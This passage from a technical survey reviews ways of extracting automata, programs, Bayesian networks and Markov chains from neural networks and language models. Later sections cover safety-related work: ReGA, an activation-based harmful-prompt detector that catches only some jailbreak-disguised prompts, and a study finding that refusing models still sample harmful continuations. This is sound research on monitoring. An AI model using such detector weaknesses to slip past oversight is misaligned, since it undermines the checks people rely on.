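The model's predictions depend only on the deepest layer's features. Once the values of the label's parents are known, the earlier layers cannot affect the prediction, and when Alshareef changed a feature in an earlier layer, no predictions changed. With five features, the classifier is in effect a lookup table with 5^5 = 3,125 rows. Five coarse features retain a remarkable amount of the information needed to recognise digits, but we learn little from this result about how the earlier layers produce them.

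The second experiment made every feature a parent of the label. With nine features and four intervals each, the label's table has 4^9 = 262,144 rows. This was the largest model Alshareef could run. The model reached 93.1% on MNIST, compared with 99.4% for the original network, and 63.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.0%.

These figures measure accuracy against the true labels, not fidelity to the network. They still limit how often the two models can agree, because the models must agree when both are correct and disagree when only one is. In the first experiment, agreement on the MNIST test images lies between 95.5% and 99.9% for the largest model. On CIFAR-10, it lies between 44% and 82%. Comparing the two models' predictions directly would have measured agreement more precisely. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true agreement rate within two percentage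 points of the measured one, with 99.9% confidence.

Alshareef also fitted the label's table to the true labels instead of the network's answers. This produces a second classifier that uses the network's features but need not repeat its mistakes. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, for example, the second classifier was right up to 40% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% for the network. Alshareef concludes that the Bayesian network is more robust, but the attacks targeted the neural network, so they do not show how well the Bayesian network would withstand an attack designed for it. Giving different answers from the neural network also makes the Bayesian network a less faithful model of what the neural network does under attack.

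### Observed and causal relationships

Berthier and colleagues describe the arrows as causal. The arrows point the right way, since earlier layers determine later ones, but the probabilities come only from observation. Suppose the only input feature in the example model is x1, and x2 always equals 1 − x1 in the dataset. Whenever x1 is above 0.5, x2 is below 0.5, so the table gives a probability of 1 that h1 is positive when x1 is high. If we set x1 high ourselves and let x2 vary freely, the probability is only 0.75.

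An earlier method avoids this problem by intervening on the network, as researchers also do to test causal claims about symbolic models of networks. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) trained autoencoders on the activations of several layers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed form is a set of small images, each intended to show one concept. Harradon and colleagues blanked out each image at random with probability 0.1 and recorded the effect on later layers. They then reduced each image to its average, divided the averages into two bins and fitted a Bayesian network to the results.

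For a network that detects pedestrians, they calculated each concept's average effect on the probability of the output. A concept that seemed to represent a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to represent feet had an effect of only 0.0007. These effects are better evidence of influence than the weights in the 2022 study, because they come from changing the network's internal state and rerunning the later layers. However, the names of the concepts come from looking at similar images, and the paper does not report how well the Bayesian network predicts the effects of new interventions. Like the later model, it has no arrows between concepts in the same layer, so it can make the same kind of independence error.

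### Tracking the joint distribution

A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that directly builds on the construction of Berthier and colleagues. The closest recent work, *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026), divides the input space into cells and calculates how probability flows from them through the layers. At each step, it assumes that the probability in a cell is spread evenly over the cell's points. The result describes average behaviour and does not give a sound bound.

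Unlike the Bayesian network, this method tracks the neurons of a layer together. In one of the paper's examples, the two inputs are whole numbers from −3 to 3, all equally likely, and both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 + x2). The method correctly calculates that both are zero with probability 4/7 and both positive with probability 3/7. A Bayesian network given only the sign of each input would treat the neurons as independent given those signs, and would assign a probability of 16% to patterns where these two identical neurons differ.

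The number of joint cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons or pixels. To analyse an MNIST classifier, Zhang and Wiklicky divide each image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and make every block completely dark or completely bright. This leaves 2^16 = 65,536 possible images, few enough to run through the network, but hardly any of them look like handwritten digits. They report, for instance, that the network tends to treat a bright top-left corner as a sign of a 3, but this may be true only of the block images and not of real ones.

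## Finite automata and programs extracted from sequence networks

A recurrent network applies the same functions at every step of a sequence, so a model of one step can describe its behaviour on sequences of any length. At each step, the network uses the next symbol to update its state vector h, then computes its output from h. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) replaces h with one of finitely many states. It has a start state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The DFA accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

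The parity language contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Its smallest DFA has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them, and a 0 changes nothing. The following recurrent network, whose state is a single number, almost implements this DFA:

new h = h + x·(1 − 1.9·h), starting from h = 0, and accepting if h > 0.5.

A 0 leaves h unchanged, and a 1 replaces it with 1 − 0.9·h. Successive 1s give 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and so on, so h is high after an odd number of 1s and low after an even number. But the values drift towards 0.526, and after thirty 1s h is 0.504. The network is therefore correct on every string with fewer than thirty 1s and accepts every string with thirty or more. The smallest DFA that matches it exactly has 30 states.

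### Dividing the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the state vectors of trained networks form clusters, and treated the clusters as the states of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). Their method divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells for N neurons. It feeds in strings, shortest first, and records which cell each symbol leads to. Each new cell becomes a state, and the search continues only from the first vector that reached it. When no new cells appear, a standard algorithm merges equivalent states. The method uses the smallest q that gives a DFA consistent with the training strings.

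With q = 2, the example network gives the two-state parity DFA. Even q = 20 gives the same DFA after merging, because the search returns to a known cell before h drifts far enough to cause an error.

Omlin and Giles's own networks also became less reliable on long strings. They trained networks with eight state neurons on 1,000 strings from a language with a ten-state DFA. The average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols, but about 4.6% on strings of 100 or 1,000 symbols.

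The number of cells makes the method impractical for larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried it with q = 2 on networks with at least 50 state neurons, which have at least 2^50 cells. After 1,000 seconds, the method had not produced a complete DFA, and the partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states.

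### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a DFA by asking whether given strings are in the language (membership questions) and whether a proposed DFA is correct (equivalence questions). If the proposed DFA is wrong, the answer must include a string that it misclassifies. If every answer is correct and the language is regular, L* finds the smallest DFA in polynomial time. Without such questions, finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes.

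L* first queries the example network on the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts only 1, so 1 must lead to a new state. L* then queries 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. Every transition from a known state now leads to a known state, so L* proposes the two-state parity DFA.

Membership questions only require running the network, but equivalence questions are generally intractable. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed DFA with a second automaton, built from a partition of the network's state space. The partition starts as a single cell. The method explores both automata in parallel and looks for a cell that corresponds to two different DFA states. When it finds one, it takes two strings that lead to the cell and adds a continuation after which the DFA accepts one string and rejects the other. It then runs both extended strings through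 the network:

- If the network disagrees with the DFA on either string, that string goes back to L* as a counterexample, and L* refines the DFA.
- If the network agrees with the DFA on both, the partition is too coarse, and the method splits the cell.

In the example, the empty string and 1 both lead to the only cell but reach different DFA states. The network rejects the empty string and accepts 1, as the DFA predicts, so the method splits the cell at h = 0.5, halfway between the two strings' values of h. The next search finds no conflict, and the method accepts the parity DFA.

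It never ran a string longer than two symbols, so it missed the error at thirty 1s. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the DFA and the partition does not prove that the DFA matches the network. But their method guarantees that every counterexample is genuine and that the DFA is never more complicated than the network's behaviour requires.

### Early results and adversarial inputs

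These experiments used gated recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs), which were then in wide use. For seven standard test languages whose DFAs have at most five states, the method recovered the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages. With a 30-second limit, 36 extractions produced a DFA for exactly the language the network had been trained on. Another stopped too early and returned a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly.

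A harder test used strings of letters and balanced parentheses. No DFA recognises this language, because nesting can be arbitrarily deep. L* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample and reached depth 8 within 400 seconds. When random strings were used instead of the partition to answer equivalence questions, L* reached only depth 2 or 3. The partition method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

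Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method quickly found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", while random sampling found no errors in the same 400 seconds. But the extraction failed, because the last DFA had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings hardly more often than chance. Comparing a network with a candidate DFA can therefore reveal errors even when no usable DFA results.

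### A statistical guarantee

Angluin also proposed a version of L* that replaces the equivalence question with a test on random strings, as *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Mayr and Yovine applied this idea to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018). The method needs no access to the network's internal state.

The sample-size bound from the first section covers a single test, but L* may propose many DFAs, and each one gets another chance to pass by luck. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore test the DFA from round i on a fresh sample of

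n = (i·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

strings. A DFA with an error rate above ε then passes round i with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to less than δ, however many rounds there are. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, round 1 needs 761 strings and round 10 needs 1,384, compared with 691 for a single test.

L* may never finish if the network's language is not regular, so the method also limits the number of states. If it reaches the limit while the DFA still disagrees with the network on some sampled strings, the guarantee weakens. For a network trained on two kinds of brackets, Mayr and colleagues set ε to 0.005%, but the error bound they obtained averaged 16%.

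An extracted DFA may also mislead about whether the network satisfies a property. One network had learned which sequences of actions a cruise controller allows. Of the seven DFAs extracted from it, five violated a rule about braking, but the network rejected every counterexample they produced. Mayr and colleagues avoid such spurious counterexamples by learning a DFA of the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. This DFA can have an accepting state only if the network has accepted a forbidden string, so an accepting state proves that the network violates the property.

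They used this approach on a network that classifies file-system logs as normal or anomalous. In testing, the network had never labelled an anomalous log as normal. The DFA of violations showed that it could make this mistake when a message type absent from all the normal training logs appeared in one of the first two positions. An empty DFA of violations, however, shows only that no sampled string violated the property, so it adds little to ordinary random testing.

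The guarantee is also weak for rare or long strings. If the tester samples only strings of up to 29 symbols, the parity DFA always passes on the example network. On random strings of 100 symbols, which nearly always contain at least thirty 1s, the DFA and the network disagree about half the time. Valid email addresses pose a similar problem because they make up fewer than one in a million random strings made from the 38 characters in that experiment, so a DFA that rejects everything would almost certainly pass a test against a network that had learned the rule perfectly.

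### Automata over infinite alphabets

L* must test every symbol in every state, which is impossible when the inputs are real numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels transitions with intervals instead of symbols. The user first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method then runs the network on sample sequences and arranges the runs in a tree, in which sequences share a path as long as their inputs belong to the same classes. Each node stores a box that contains the network's state vectors at that point. Finally, the method merges nodes that give the same answer and whose box centres lie in similar directions from the origin.

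Slimi and colleagues adapted the seven standard test languages to numbers between −10 and 10. They extracted automata with one to four states, in a few seconds each, and measured 100% fidelity on all seven. These languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so a good choice of classes reduces the problem to two symbols. Real inputs may have no such obvious division. The automaton is also not sound, even though the boxes come from abstract interpretation. Merging can make it accept strings that the network rejects, and too small a sample can make it reject strings that the network accepts.

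### How training produces an automaton

Slimi and colleagues extend the method that Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. Merrill and Tsilivis found that the extracted automata tended to shrink when training continued after the network had learned the task, which suggested that training itself merges states.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed the process directly. They trained a recurrent network with 100 neurons on the parity of every string of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. Then states began to merge. Once all transitions led back to existing states, the error fell at all string lengths at once,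 including lengths far beyond those in training. The final automaton still had redundant states, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity DFA.

Their explanation relies on the network's output changing smoothly with its state. Suppose two strings lead to nearby state vectors and require the same answers after every continuation. If the network already gives the right answer for one string, moving the other string's vector closer improves the answer for that other string. Training therefore pulls the two vectors together. Van Rossem and Saxe derived that the vectors merge completely only if there is enough training data, the initial weights are small enough, and the strings are long enough. In their experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged required the same answers after every continuation.

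This also explains why the example network eventually makes an error. Its states after zero, two and four 1s are 0, 0.1 and 0.181, which are close but have not merged, so the small differences add up.

### From automata to Python

A DFA for adding numbers may need a large table of transitions, while a program needs only a few lines. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data, then simplifies that network's weights without changing what it computes. If the network's state vectors form 2^b clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a combination of b bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it treats them as integers. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can treat them as 1, 2,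 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the transitions between these bits or integers.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the state vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program used the method taught in school, which adds the two digits and the carry, then passes on a new carry. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof applies only to the program, and the evidence that the program matches the network still comes from tests.

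MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning it produced a program with 100% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 when given only examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures came from the extraction.

Simplifying the weights makes the extracted program easier to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 483 and −187. With the step included, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

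### Decompiling transformers

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each position in a sequence uses a mechanism called attention to take a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Transformers have no single state that they update at each step. The programming language RASP has operations that match a transformer's: "select" chooses positions, "aggregate" averages their contents, and other operations transform each position separately.

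Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small trained transformers into a version of RASP. The first translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its activations, can be replaced by linear functions. But it can be enormous, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string. The method then removes parts that have little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with simple named operations where possible. For this network, it reduced the program to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one.

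Other programs were similarly readable. To copy a string with no repeated symbols, one network finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Another checks brackets nested up to four deep by comparing the shares of opening and closing brackets. Shares alone do not give the depth, so the program also uses the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once and so serves as a unit for counting.

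The networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and Huang and colleagues tested whether they still worked on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the network, at every relevant position, on at least 90% of random inputs:

| | Worked on longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Did not work on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
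|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers which handle longer inputs often contain a simple program, while the others probably rely on shortcuts that can't be written as a short program. The first conclusion is well supported, although a 90% match can still miss rare behaviour. The second is less certain, because a failed decompilation may reflect a limitation of the method rather than the lack of a simple program in the network. The method also failed on five networks that handled longer strings. For example, it succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for depth three because the normalisation step could not be made linear.

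### What defeats extraction

A finite automaton cannot count without limit, because each new count needs a new state. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) pointed out that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can recognize. Programs can avoid this problem by storing numbers. For example, MIPS produced a correct program for a running total, but it failed to extract one for balanced parentheses.

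Large alphabets make L* slow even when the language is simple. A DFA with 100 states over the 38 characters of the email experiment has 3,800 transitions to check, while one over a vocabulary of 50,000 words has five million. Grouping symbols into classes reduces this number, but it works only if the network responds the same way to every symbol in a class.

MIPS failed to extract programs for finding the most frequent number in a list because the recurrent networks stored information in continuous variables, which it could not convert into bits or integers. The decompiled transformer performed much the same task in three lines, because its programming language can represent averages directly. MIPS can also fail when the states are nearly discrete, because noise can make a few entries in the transition table wrong. No short formula then fits all the entries, even when a person could guess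 the intended rule.

The successes so far involve small networks, each trained on one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, such as copying, but they have not yet tested their method on a language model.

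## Markov chains and weighted automata for language models

A deterministic automaton accepts or rejects a string, but a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. A simpler model that replaces a language model therefore needs probabilities on its transitions. A Markov chain has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, fixed probabilities for which state comes next. The Markov property is that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it.

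### Failure probabilities on a chain

Suppose a system starts in state S. From S it finishes with probability 0.9 and runs into trouble, state R, with probability 0.1. From R it returns to S with probability 0.5 and fails with probability 0.5. Let s and r be the probabilities of eventually failing from S and from R. Each is an average over the possible next states:

s = 0.9·0 + 0.1·r

r = 0.5·s + 0.5·1

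Substituting the second equation into the first gives s = 0.05·s + 0.05, so s = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Starting from R, the probability of failure is 52.6%. The probability of ever reaching a particular state is called a reachability probability. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute it for chains with hundreds of thousands of states.

Suppose the transition probabilities came from 950 recorded runs, which visited S 1,000 times and R 100 times. Fifty of the runs failed, and 50/950 is also 5.3%. If we count transitions over complete runs, the chain always gives the failure rate of those runs, even when the Markov property is false.

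A chain is more useful for questions we can't answer directly from the runs. For example, if a repair halved the chance of failing from R, s would fall to 2.7%. But this answer does rely on the Markov property, because it assumes that a system returning from R to S has the same chance of failing as one that has never left S.

### Model-checking the text itself

Text generation is exactly a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far, because the next token's probabilities depend only on that text. This chain is difficult to work with because it has so many states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token continuations.

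*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that explores only the most likely continuations. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state, which it does not explore further. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain for five tokens from Mistral-7B after "The player won because" had about 260,000 states. It took over six hours to build and about seven hours to check. The probability of reaching text that leaned towards male terms was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms.

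These figures are exact for the restricted process but much less informative about Mistral-7B itself. Keeping at least 80% of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total, and not even that if the limit of k tokens applies first. The unexplored texts could therefore add 67 percentage points or more to either figure. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 random continuations would give a much tighter estimate. The tree search is better suited to rare outcomes, because it can find a specific text and compute its exact probability.

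*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of tree on models that refused every harmful request when they always chose the most likely token. The paper found that harmful continuations still had a probability of 0.004 for two of the models and 0.211 for another.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turn the unexplored probability into a bound. Let p be the probability, on the restricted chain, of completing an output with some property, and let u be the total probability of the paths that the chain abandons. Then

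p ≤ true probability ≤ p + u.

The lower bound holds because every path in the chain keeps its original probability. The upper bound covers the worst case, in which every abandoned path would have led to an output with the property.

They tested this on small GPT-2 models that list the manufacturing steps for a part. The model trained on 15% of the possible parts gave the right answer for every test part when it always chose the most likely token. When it samples tokens instead, the chain gives an average lower bound of 90.7% on the probability of a valid plan and leaves 9.3% unresolved. All of this 9.3% could be valid plans under the paper's own theorem, though the paper presents it as a hidden risk. For the model trained on 1% of the parts, the bounds are 12.8% and 99.1%, too far apart to be useful.

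Exploring more of the abandoned paths narrows the interval, much as refinement does for merged networks. Five rounds of this exploration reduced the median unresolved probability from 4.8% to 3.5% for the model trained on 30% of the parts, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the one trained on 1%.

The lower bounds are most useful for good outcomes. For 97% of the test parts, the model trained on 30% of the parts had at least a 90% probability of putting the manufacturing steps in an acceptable order, and the true share is at least that high. The bounds are less useful for bad outcomes, because a violation may lie on an abandoned path.

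A second test used a model with 87 million parameters that generates molecules as strings of symbols. The chains were up to 20 tokens deep, averaged 13,150 states and took about eight minutes each to build. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, completed strings accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average, and valid molecules for 8.4%. Checking only whether strings were complete would have missed most of these errors.

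### Chains built from activations

A chain with one state for every text explains little, because it merely lists what the model might write. To get a smaller chain, researchers group the language model's internal states. The usual method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record its activations at each token.
2. Reduce the activations to a few dimensions, usually with PCA.
3. Divide the reduced space into grid cells or clusters, and treat each one as a state.
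4. Count how often each state follows each other state, and convert the counts into probabilities.
5. Attach a meaning to each state, such as the share of harmful texts among those that reach it.

DeepStellar, an early system, models recurrent networks as Markov chains. It uses the chains to measure test coverage and to detect adversarial inputs, with a reported accuracy of 97%.

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models. Llama-7B's activations come to 131,072 numbers per token (32 layers of 4,096), so the reduction in step 2 discards a great deal. Detection quality is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal input as more suspicious than a random normal one, with 0.5 for guessing. LUNA scored up to 0.83 on adversarial inputs, but the study tried 180 combinations of settings, and the choice of settings strongly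 affected the quality of the chain.

LUNA can also fit a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states we cannot see. Each state produces a visible symbol according to fixed probabilities, and we infer the state from the symbols. Suppose the system from the first example is in R with probability 0.1 and otherwise in S. It shows a warning 60% of the time in R and 5% of the time in S. After a warning, the probability that it is in R rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. In LUNA, the visible symbols are the cells or clusters from step 3, and the standard Baum–Welch algorithm fits the probabilities.

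Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, look only for information related to safety. They record the middle layer's activations on 640 safe and harmful texts, reduce them to eight dimensions and form 32 clusters, which serve as states. Each state's score is the share of its texts that are safe. They count transitions only in safe texts, so transitions that are rare in those texts get a low probability. A new text's score is the sum of the scores of its last three states and the probabilities of the two transitions between them.

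Averaged over six models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations. With a threshold chosen on the training texts, ReGA detected 87% of harmful inputs from other datasets and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. But it detected only 35% of harmful prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and 14% in the hardest set.

Focusing on safety seems to matter more than the chain itself. On one set of harmful prompts, ReGA detected 81%, while a chain built with LUNA's method detected 21%. The transitions still help, since the AUROC for prompts was 0.920 with the state scores alone, 0.865 with the transitions alone and 0.975 with both. Wei and colleagues use the chain only to score texts. They never compute the probability that a model will reach a harmful state, and their chain would give the wrong value because they leave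 harmful texts out of the transition counts.

### Chains of an agent's actions

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) build Markov chains from what an AI agent does instead of from its activations, so they don't need access to the model's internals. They recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 practice machines. A language model sorted every action and its result into categories. An algorithm called Alergia then arranged the runs in a tree and merged nodes with similar futures, as some methods do to extract automata from recurrent networks.

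Two related systems, ProbGuard and Trace2Chain, define their states in advance. Alergia can instead create two states with the same label if different things tend to happen after them, so a state can reflect earlier events that its label leaves out.

The chains show habits that are hard to see in a single log. On one machine, after finding the weakness it needed, the agent succeeded immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Merging states to make the chains easier to read reduced one from 57 states to seven and another from 41 to seven, but it can hide important steps.

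They also used the chains to guide smaller models by suggesting one action at a time. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with this guidance, up from 1 of 60. The suggestions drew on commands recorded from the larger model, so the chain's structure may explain only part of the gain.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of the chains to future work, and 20 runs would support only weak conclusions. In one chain, every path ends in success, but by the counting argument above, this means only that every recorded run succeeded. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

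### Comparing a recovered chain with the true one

Nobody knows the correct Markov chain for a language model, if there is one, so it is hard to tell whether a recovered chain describes something the model learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with known transition probabilities.

Each hidden Markov model had four hidden states and six visible symbols. The transition probabilities were the same in every model, but the models differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the states. In the easy version, the first state produced its most common symbol 78% of the time. In the hard version, it did so only 24% of the time, and its other symbols were nearly as common. X trained five two-layer transformers on each version. Every transformer predicted the next symbol almost as well as the best possible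 predictor, which knows the true probabilities.

X then grouped each transformer's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the four true states, and counted transitions on new sequences. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. X compared the results with three controls: the same clusters with shuffled labels, states assigned at random, and clusters from an untrained transformer with the same design.

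| Transition error | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the untrained transformer does almost as well as the trained one, and the difference of about 0.006 is well within the variation between runs. The easy result is therefore little evidence that the transformer learned the four states, even though it looks strong compared with the shuffled and random controls. Even without training, a transformer's activations depend on the symbols it has just read. In the easy version those symbols largely reveal the hidden state, so clustering the activations recovers the transitions in the data whether or not the network has learned them.

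The medium version gives better evidence of learning. Training reduced the error in all five pairs of networks, by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, the method recovered nothing, although the transformers still predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. A network can therefore perform a task well without its activations forming clusters that match the process behind the data.

X also tested how close the recovered states are to having the Markov property. In the easy version, knowing the current cluster made the next one easier to predict by 0.104 nats (a unit of information). Also knowing the cluster before that added 0.011 nats, whereas it would add nothing if the Markov property held exactly. The gains were 0.032 and 0.005 nats in the medium version, and there was no meaningful gain in the hard version.

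A chain could match the true transitions and still have nothing to do with the network's output. X therefore replaced the activation at one position with an activation from another sequence, and measured how much the prediction changed. If the clusters matter, an activation from the same cluster should change the prediction less than one from a different cluster:

| Change in prediction (KL divergence) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
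|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Activation from a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |

The difference is large in the easy version, smaller in the medium one and tiny in the hard one. A related test replaced the activation with the average activation of a chosen cluster and checked whether the prediction moved towards the symbols of the matching state. In the easy version, the right cluster reduced the distance from 0.785 to 0.323 while a wrong one increased it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters had almost the same effect.

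These tests show that the clusters are related to the network's predictions, but they can't show that training created the clusters. X does not report the same swaps for an untrained transformer, which might show a similar pattern because its output also depends on its activations.

The paper makes the swap at "resid_post_1", which is the output of the second and last layer if layers are numbered from zero, as is usual. In that case, the swap would replace the network's prediction with the one it made for the other sequence. The test would then show that sequences in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but not that the network uses the clusters in its computation.

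A second set of transition probabilities produced the same pattern across the three versions. X's method is given the number of states and uses their true labels to match the clusters, but nobody would have this information for a real language model. X concludes that the results don't support treating large language models as state machines.

An untrained control matters much more for claims about what a model has learned than for a detector such as ReGA, which is useful if it detects harmful text, whatever the source of the information. ReGA's comparison of layers gives a partial check. For Llama, the AUROC for prompts was 0.500 at the first layer, no better than guessing, and 0.996 at the middle layer. But for Vicuna it was already 0.820 at the first layer, so some of the information was available after very little processing.

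### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton generalises both deterministic automata and hidden Markov models. Each state has a starting weight and a final weight, and each transition on a symbol has a weight. The value of a string is found by multiplying the weights along each path that reads it, including the starting and final weights, and adding the results. If the weights are all 0 or 1 and each symbol leads from a state to only one next state, the automaton is deterministic. If the weights are suitable probabilities, the value is the probability of the string. Weights can also be negative, but then the states no longer have a simple meaning.

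Consider an automaton with one state and one symbol, a. At each step, it writes another a with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. A string of n symbols then has probability 0.1·0.9^n.

We can recover such an automaton from the string probabilities alone. The Hankel matrix of a function f has a row for every possible beginning p of a string and a column for every possible ending s. The entry is f(ps), the value of the two joined together. For the example, its top-left corner is

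| | empty | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| **a** | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.0729 |
| **aa** | 0.081 | 0.0729 | 0.06561 |

Each row is 0.9 times the one above, so a single row determines all the others, and the matrix has rank 1. In general, the rank of the Hankel matrix is the smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute f. Two beginnings with proportional rows have the same effect on what follows, so the automaton doesn't need separate states for them.

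Spectral learning uses this fact to build small automata. It computes a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by size. Keeping only the r largest pieces (a truncated SVD) gives an approximate automaton with r states. The transition weights for each symbol come from a second matrix, built from the same strings with that symbol inserted between the beginning and the ending.

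### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose applying spectral learning to language models. They first rewrite a transformer with one attention layer as a recurrent network, then extract a weighted automaton from it.

In attention, every token i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the last token has a query vector q. The output is a weighted average of the values:

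output = Σ e^(q·kᵢ)·vᵢ / Σ e^(q·kᵢ).

A recurrent network can compute this average one token at a time. It stores the logarithm of the total weight so far and the average so far. For each new token, it adds the token's weight to the total and moves the average towards the token's value, in proportion to the token's share of the new total.

The idea works, but the published version has a mistake. The update already keeps a running average, yet the final step divides by the total weight again. Suppose two tokens each have weight 1 and their values are 2 and 4. The stored average is 3, which is the correct output, but the final step divides it by 2 and returns 1.5. Removing that step fixes the problem.

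A more serious problem is that the recurrence uses the last token's query from the start, before that token has been read. The theorem therefore covers attention at one position with one fixed query, not the transformer's behaviour on every string. For the one-layer transformer defined in the paper, the query depends only on the last token, so a larger recurrent network could run one copy of the recurrence for each token in the vocabulary. This would not work for deeper transformers, where the query can depend on the whole text.

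The spectral step does not actually need the recurrence, since the transformer itself can supply the values for the Hankel matrix. For strings w of up to θ tokens, Agarwal and colleagues state the error bound

|automaton(w) − network(w)| ≤ C·η,

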